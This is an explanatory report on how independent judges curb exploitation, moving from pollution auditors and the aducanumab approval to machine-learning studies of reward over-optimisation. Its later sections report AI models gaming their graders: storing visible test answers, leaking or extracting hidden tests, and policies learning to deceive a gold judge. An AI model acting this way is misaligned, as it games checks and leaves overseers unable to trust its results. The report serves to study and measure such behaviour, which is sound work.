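Gujarat is a heavily industrialised state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, the rules bar an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and allow the regulator to decertify auditors who file false reports.

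A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Proper measurements cost much more, so some auditors probably never took them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system, and the others continued as before.

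| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, about $900 |
| Who checks the readings | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit depending on accuracy |

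Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors that they might. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutant at the same place, usually within a few weeks of each other.

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A plant that barely complies attracts little attention from the regulator, and an auditor can invent such a reading without spending any money.

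Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings at the ordinary plants as within the limit. The reform reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the reformed plants. The reform therefore did more than attract honest auditors, since the same firms behaved differently when someone else chose, paid and checked them.

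In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, the reformed plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the ordinary plants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with less than 10% for readings just above the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them.

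This experiment comes closer than any other study to directly testing whether an independent judge reduces exploitation. The researchers assigned the arrangement at random, checked the judges against a trusted measurement and tracked the true outcome as well as the reported one. Reynolds and Francis had no trusted measurement in their study of American accountants.

#### Which part of the reform worked

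The experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditors, because the researchers also changed how auditors were chosen, how much they were paid and whether their work was checked. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Auditors assigned by the regulator could still take the fee without doing the measurements, or accept a bribe, if nobody checked their readings.

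The available evidence suggests that checking auditors' work made their reports more accurate. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. At the ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured pollution at another of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

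Higher income alone probably does not explain the result. It could have helped an audit firm do better work for all its clients, but the same firms continued to report more favourable readings for the plants that paid them directly.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period auditors might start colluding with the colleges that check them.

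The reform also relied on conditions that do not exist everywhere. The law defined the limits, so the plants could not choose an easier measure, and a second team could measure the pollution again a week later with the same instruments. In a field where nobody can cheaply re-measure the true outcome, a regulator could still assign and pay auditors centrally, but would find it much harder to tell which of them were honest.

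### Aducanumab: when the regulator works with the sponsor

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how a regulator can lose its independence from the company whose drug it reviews. Biogen designed the drug to remove amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. Two large trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, tested whether it slowed patients' decline on an 18-point scale of memory, thinking and daily life.

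In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The company then analysed a larger set of data. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points, but in ENGAGE the high-dose group had declined 2% more than the placebo group.

FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen on how to analyse and present these results. The agency and the company wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, who normally receive a separate one from each. An FDA statistician disagreed with the agency's favourable view of the drug. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

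The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets it accept a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid. Biogen had already measured patients' decline in two trials, with conflicting results, so it did not need a proxy to save time. FDA staff had also told the advisers that the agency was not treating amyloid as a proxy for benefit.

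Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated and reported in December 2022 that FDA staff and Biogen had been in contact more than 100 times within a year, and that the agency had not properly recorded all the contacts. They called the collaboration atypical and criticised the agency for switching to accelerated approval late in its review, after considering it for only about three weeks. In an internal review, the FDA accepted that the contact had exceeded the norm in some respects but considered it appropriate. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general reported on 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's.

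Unlike a committee, the FDA had the patient-level data and could have refused the drug, and Biogen could not choose its reviewers. But some of the officials who judged the application had also helped build the case for it. When a company and a regulator agree on an endpoint before a trial, they limit what the company can later claim, but here they discussed how to interpret results that both had already seen.

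The European Medicines Agency's expert committee looked at the same two trials and recommended refusing the drug in December 2021. It noted that their results conflicted and that nobody had shown a link between removing amyloid and patients getting better. Brain scans had also shown swelling or bleeding in many treated patients.

In a later large trial of lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on placebo. The FDA's guess about amyloid may therefore have been partly right, although this does not show that aducanumab worked. As a condition of approval, Biogen had to run another trial to find out whether it did. Biogen abandoned both the trial and the drug in 2024, saying that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

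## Machine-learning experiments that keep the training score apart from the final judge

Machine-learning researchers can train the same model repeatedly with different scorers and fix in advance what counts as the truth. This makes exploitation much easier to measure than in medicine, where no company can develop the same drug twice and change only the judge. In most of these experiments, however, the "truth" is itself the output of a model.

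### The basic experiment

Human judgements are expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI simulated them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth by definition.

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
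2. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict those choices.
4. They optimised a language model, called the policy, to score well with one proxy. The gold scores had no influence on this step.
5. They plotted the proxy score and the gold score against the amount of optimisation.

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, much like the developer who picked the best of 100 versions. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy itself on the proxy's scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

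Two formulas fitted the gold score well. They use a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The gain in gold score is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly exploitation of the proxy reduces it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance.

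Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a gold gain of 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. At that point the developer has generated 600 times as many answers as in the first case for a slightly lower gold gain, even though the proxy score is the highest of the three.

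The selection model with normally distributed errors does not predict this fall, because in that model the true value keeps rising with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When policies were trained on scores from smaller judges that didn't reason first, their training scores rose but their gold scores eventually fell.

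The 2022 experiment found no simple rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*: with M comparisons and a limit K on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). A developer should therefore raise K only as fast as log M grows, since raising it faster risks over-optimisation.

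Under this rule, the gain grows very slowly with extra data. Doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M did almost as well (99.0%), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected from existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy or use human labels.

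#### Better graders and incomplete criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of reward that developers now use for open-ended questions. Each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a model judge applies. One judge supplied the reward during training, while a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers but had no influence on the training.

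The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, a saved version of the model. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine / science | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
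| gpt-oss-120b | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The better training judge greatly reduced exploitation without anybody acting on the panel's verdicts, so a developer can get part of the benefit by improving its own grader. But the better judge still made the same kinds of mistake as GPT-4o-mini in nearly the same proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis, reports that rubric judges in general fail mostly by accepting too much. Optimisation can exploit such errors.

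Using a better judge did not make up for the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

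This is the machine-learning equivalent of a committee that faithfully applies the sponsor's definition. An outside judge would have confirmed an improvement using the developer's rubric, but denied it if free to choose the measure. The panel's members may share faults of their own, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition.

#### Accurate judges that train worse models

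A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it works for training a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two types of judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories and one that chose without reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the simpler judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

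More training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge matched the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs, and a later version matched it on 82.3%, but training with the earlier version produced a better policy. Certifying a judge on old cases therefore does not test it under the conditions where it is most likely to fail.

It is less clear whether more capable policies exploit a judge sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar exploitation in policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But with one of Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked at around step 130 and the next largest at around step 320.

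### When the gold judge is wrong too

In other runs, Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained with these judges earned very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. By the standards of the 2022 experiment, these runs would count as a success.

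The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this result does not show that the deception works on an unrelated judge. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

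The two 2026 studies of reasoning judges seem to contradict each other. Reasoning judges produced higher gold scores than non-reasoning judges in the study by Liu and colleagues, but usually lower ones in the study by Raychev and colleagues. This may be because the gold judge reasoned before scoring in the first study but not in the second. If so, part of each result reflects similarity to the gold judge rather than the quality of the answers.

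Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility themselves. They had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two types of judge. It chose the story from the simpler judge's policy in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a confidence interval of 42% to 63%), so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the gold ratings. In one run with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories began with the same line, and few human readers would consider that good writing.

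Unlike a death or a heart attack, a gold score is therefore not a true outcome. The gold model for creative writing had learned from Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of story pairs, all written by people. Nobody had checked whether it still agreed with readers about stories from an optimised policy. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any difference between the preferences recorded in the labels and what people want.

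### Stopping, selecting and retraining

In the basic experiment, the gold scorer shows that the policy is exploiting the proxy but does not reduce the exploitation. A separate judge reduces it only if someone uses the judge's scores to stop the training, select a version of the policy or retrain the proxy.

The simplest response is to stop training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score was still at or close to its highest at the end, so it gave no reason to stop.

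The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. When this difference stopped shrinking, the panel's score had usually stopped rising too, and the two turning points were within 100 steps of each other in all four runs. A developer could use this sign to stop training earlier, but the researchers had reason to trust it only because they could check it against the panel's verdicts.

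A developer can also keep the version with the highest gold rating. One of Raychev and colleagues' policies fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501. Elo ratings, also used in chess, are based on pairwise wins. Choosing the peak version would have avoided that loss, but the 803 would probably be too high, like the winning score among the 100 versions.

Retraining the proxy makes the heaviest use of the gold scorer. After each round of optimisation, the gold scorer labels the policy's latest answers, and the developer trains a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four, but the ordinary selection on noise would remain however many rounds were used.

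Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy of 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation tended to fall from round to round, and the best method trained each new proxy reward model on all the labels collected so far. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

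Each of these uses makes the judge less independent, for the same reason that repeated checks make a holdout set less reliable. Choosing one of 18 checkpoints reveals little about the judge's errors, but training on thousands of its labels can teach the proxy those errors, which the policy then learns to exploit. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to supply the labels and to measure the improvement, so the rise in its scores cannot show how much a separate judge's scores would have risen.

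The clearest warning comes from Liu and colleagues, whose policies deceived the gold judge. The policies never trained directly on its scores, but its judgements and reasoning had reached them through the smaller judges. None of these experiments measured how many times a judge can be used before it becomes unreliable.

### Several reward models instead of a separate judge

A form of separation that takes fewer resources is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. It helps when one member overrates an answer but the others do not. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), tried two cautious ways of combining scores. One takes the lowest score from any member, and the other lowers an answer's score when the members disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises the result as a substantial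 reduction in over-optimisation, particularly when the training labels contained errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. Some ensembles combined models with different pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In others, the models shared that stage and differed only in their final training. The first kind was harder to exploit, but neither kind prevented exploitation completely, because all the models in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that ensembles cannot eliminate the problem without more information about answers unlike those in their training data.

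Choosing members from different companies may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared substantially more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models, though they measured correlation differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would make ensembles less useful over time. Using a different type of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models. Disagreements among the human raters may explain some of these errors.

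### Tests that the programmer cannot see

Software allows a stricter experiment because ordinary programs can judge the results. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs code over many steps, sees some of the tests while it works. The researchers hide the other tests and run them at the end. If an agent passes 100% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 30 percentage points.

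*SpecBench* (2026) measures exploitation in long programming tasks by the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Pass rates on the visible tests were uniform, but the gap grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents had built features that worked separately but failed when combined. Others had stored the visible tests' expected answers in a table instead of writing the program.

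Both count as exploitation, but only the second is clearly cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking, since a genuine attempt can contain a bug that only the hidden tests detect. It therefore checks for signs of cheating, such as copied test values. It also counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that fails everything would appear not to cheat.

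Hidden tests can miss cheating too. *EvilGenie* (2025) combined them with other automatic checks, and people then reviewed the flagged solutions. In three cases, Claude wrote the expected answers into its code for only some of the visible tests and failed the rest. A comparison limited to programs with perfect visible scores would have missed these attempts.

Keeping the tests hidden takes care. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests to extend the same software. In an early run, the researchers graded each request inside the agent's own workspace, which left the hidden tests where the agent could see them during later requests. They then reran the experiment and graded a throwaway copy of the workspace instead.

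The leaked tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The agents gained about as much when extending code written by people as code written by agents, so the difference in scores between the two kinds of code hardly changed. The leak therefore distorted the scores more than the comparison, as happens when blinded assessors miss the same number of heart attacks in both groups of a trial. Some of the rise may also have been a real improvement, because the leaked tests covered existing features and would have helped an agent avoid breaking them.

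### Judges related to the models they judge

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. Its size and direction vary. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

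Language models used as judges can still favour their own outputs when given detailed criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. One suspected cause is that judges favour text they find predictable, so the researchers compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but 1.03 on HealthBench. When a judge correctly recognised its own output on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88.

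This makes AI judges hard to blind. A judge that recognises a model's style can identify the model even without its name, just as an X-ray that showed a ceramic implant revealed the treatment. Showing the name does not solve the problem either. According to earlier research that *UDA* cites, seeing real names reduced large models' preference for their own answers but increased that of smaller models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels identifying the author can bias a judge in either direction.

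A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text from an existing model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured students whose training text came from the judge itself, from a model derived from the judge or one the judge was derived from, or from another model in the same family. The paper calls this preference leakage and considers it harder to detect than other known biases. An outside evaluator who uses a popular model as the judge may therefore favour systems trained on that model's text, even with no financial or organisational tie to their developers.

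## The same AI work scored by developers and by outsiders

Researchers can retrain small AI models with a different judge, but only the company that builds a leading model can retrain that model. Outsiders can sometimes rescore the leading model's outputs, or run the same model on the same test under their own conditions. Comparing their scores with the developer's is the nearest AI equivalent to the clinical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients. In those trials, the assessors differed mainly in whether they knew which treatment each patient had received. In AI, the developer and the outsider often also use different criteria, software or versions of the model, so a gap between their scores has several possible explanations.

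### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. In each task, a model gets a description of a real problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model proposes a change without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if the new code passes all of them. In real projects, changes are judged more strictly by the maintainers, the programmers in charge of the code, who decide whether to merge a change into the official version.

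METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions on the same pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to the code. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions.

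To measure that noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long ago. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

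The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would turn the same 34% into 62% or 42%. There would still be a gap at either end of that range, but its exact size is uncertain.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change, which makes this one of the few partly blinded comparisons in AI evaluation. A maintainer could still have recognised an old change to their own project, or the style of an AI. METR also told the maintainers that the changes had passed automatic tests and asked them to overlook missing tests. Both may have made them more lenient towards the AI-written changes.

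The maintainers also applied different standards from the tests. They rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but rejected others because the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of these problems.

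A stricter judge would give lower scores even if developers were not exploiting the tests. If they were, we would expect test scores to rise faster than merge rates from one model to the next. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for one of the three projects merge rates rose faster instead. The study is much better evidence that test scores overstate how useful the code is than that this overstatement is growing. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

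### When the tests are wrong

Automatic tests can also fail a correct solution. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying experts to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

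In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked features that the description left out.

METR mostly reviewed passes, so it could find few undeserved failures. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so it was likely to find undeserved failures and miss undeserved passes. Similarly, a clinical committee that sees only the events hospitals report will miss the ones they fail to report. Someone who read only OpenAI's list of faulty tests would conclude that the benchmark understates what models can do, whereas METR's study alone would suggest that the benchmark overstates it.

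OpenAI did check for one kind of undeserved pass, in which a model has already seen the task in training, and found it in its own models as well as its competitors'. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included information it had memorized from the project's release notes.

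OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. The company then had two groups judge the same 286 tasks:

- AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
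- Five engineers reviewed each one, forming their own view before they looked at the AI analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

The two groups disagreed most about tests that were too lenient. Engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

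OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models were scoring 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones, which the models passed through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Outsiders had also found problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who checked the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The programmer had raised this with the benchmark's creators and received no reply. The comparison site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Without the tasks with lenient tests, OpenAI's two totals fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the programmer's range, so the developer and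 the outsider roughly agree when they count the same thing.

Agreement is less informative if the outsider uses the developer's result as a guide. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is a sensible way to find faults in new software, but an evaluator who gets a different number will first look for a mistake in their own set-up, so the eventual match is weak evidence that the developer's score was right.

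### Research papers judged by the people who knew the answer

No automatic test can determine whether research is worth publishing. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review. The company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance.

Blinding does not make peer reviewers' verdicts reliable. The NeurIPS conference has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

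Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, used expert judges instead. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without help. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw nearly all the same failures.

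These reviewers knew the subject unusually well, but they were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A researcher might well judge an AI harshly for approaching the same problem differently, and two papers are too few to estimate how much this affected their reviews.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the reviewers' opinions. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit and would have been rejected unread. One had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' own paper had 15. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers also listed many of the same faults as the researchers, such as hand-picked examples and claims that went far beyond the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out, however, that both papers were bad, so AI reviewers that reject everything would have looked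 just as accurate.

The verdict also depended on the AI reviewer. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance over repeated rounds, but an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the outside tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The result depends heavily on who marks the tasks. Using SWE-benchVerified, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because few of the tasks are long.

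METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of software tasks and published the results in June. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

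METR then had to decide what to do with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

This is an adjudication problem, because people can agree on what the model did in each run and still disagree on whether it counts as a success. A few disputed runs can change the result substantially. As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success.

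Suppose also that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long. The time horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success at 16 hours:

- With cheating as failure, the odds are 3 to 7 and the horizon is about 7 hours.
- Without the disputed runs, the odds are even and the horizon is 16 hours.
- With cheating as success, the odds are 7 to 3 and the horizon is about 37 hours.

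Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model cheated on tasks of typical difficulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success treats exploiting the test as skill. METR's usual rule is the sensible one for someone who wants working software, because a program that only retrieves a test's answer is of no use outside the test.

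METR had a standard rule before it saw these results, and it published all three estimates. An organisation that could choose its rule after seeing the results could have reported a horizon more than 20 times as long without misstating any facts. With the same freedom, the sponsor of PARAGON-HF could have chosen between two honest counts of heart-failure admissions, though those were much closer.

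All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a legitimate success under every rule. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which makes cheating easier to spot. METR also says that the wording of its own instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors by looking at the long-term trend and at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The outsider's overall judgement therefore relied partly on the developer's measurements. (OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication.)

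### One model in two test set-ups

The non-profit ARC Prize builds benchmarks on which people do well and AI models do badly. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for using fewer actions.

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that passes it each picture of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

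The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it wrote. The other version, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise older material when the record gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
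|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better scores were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

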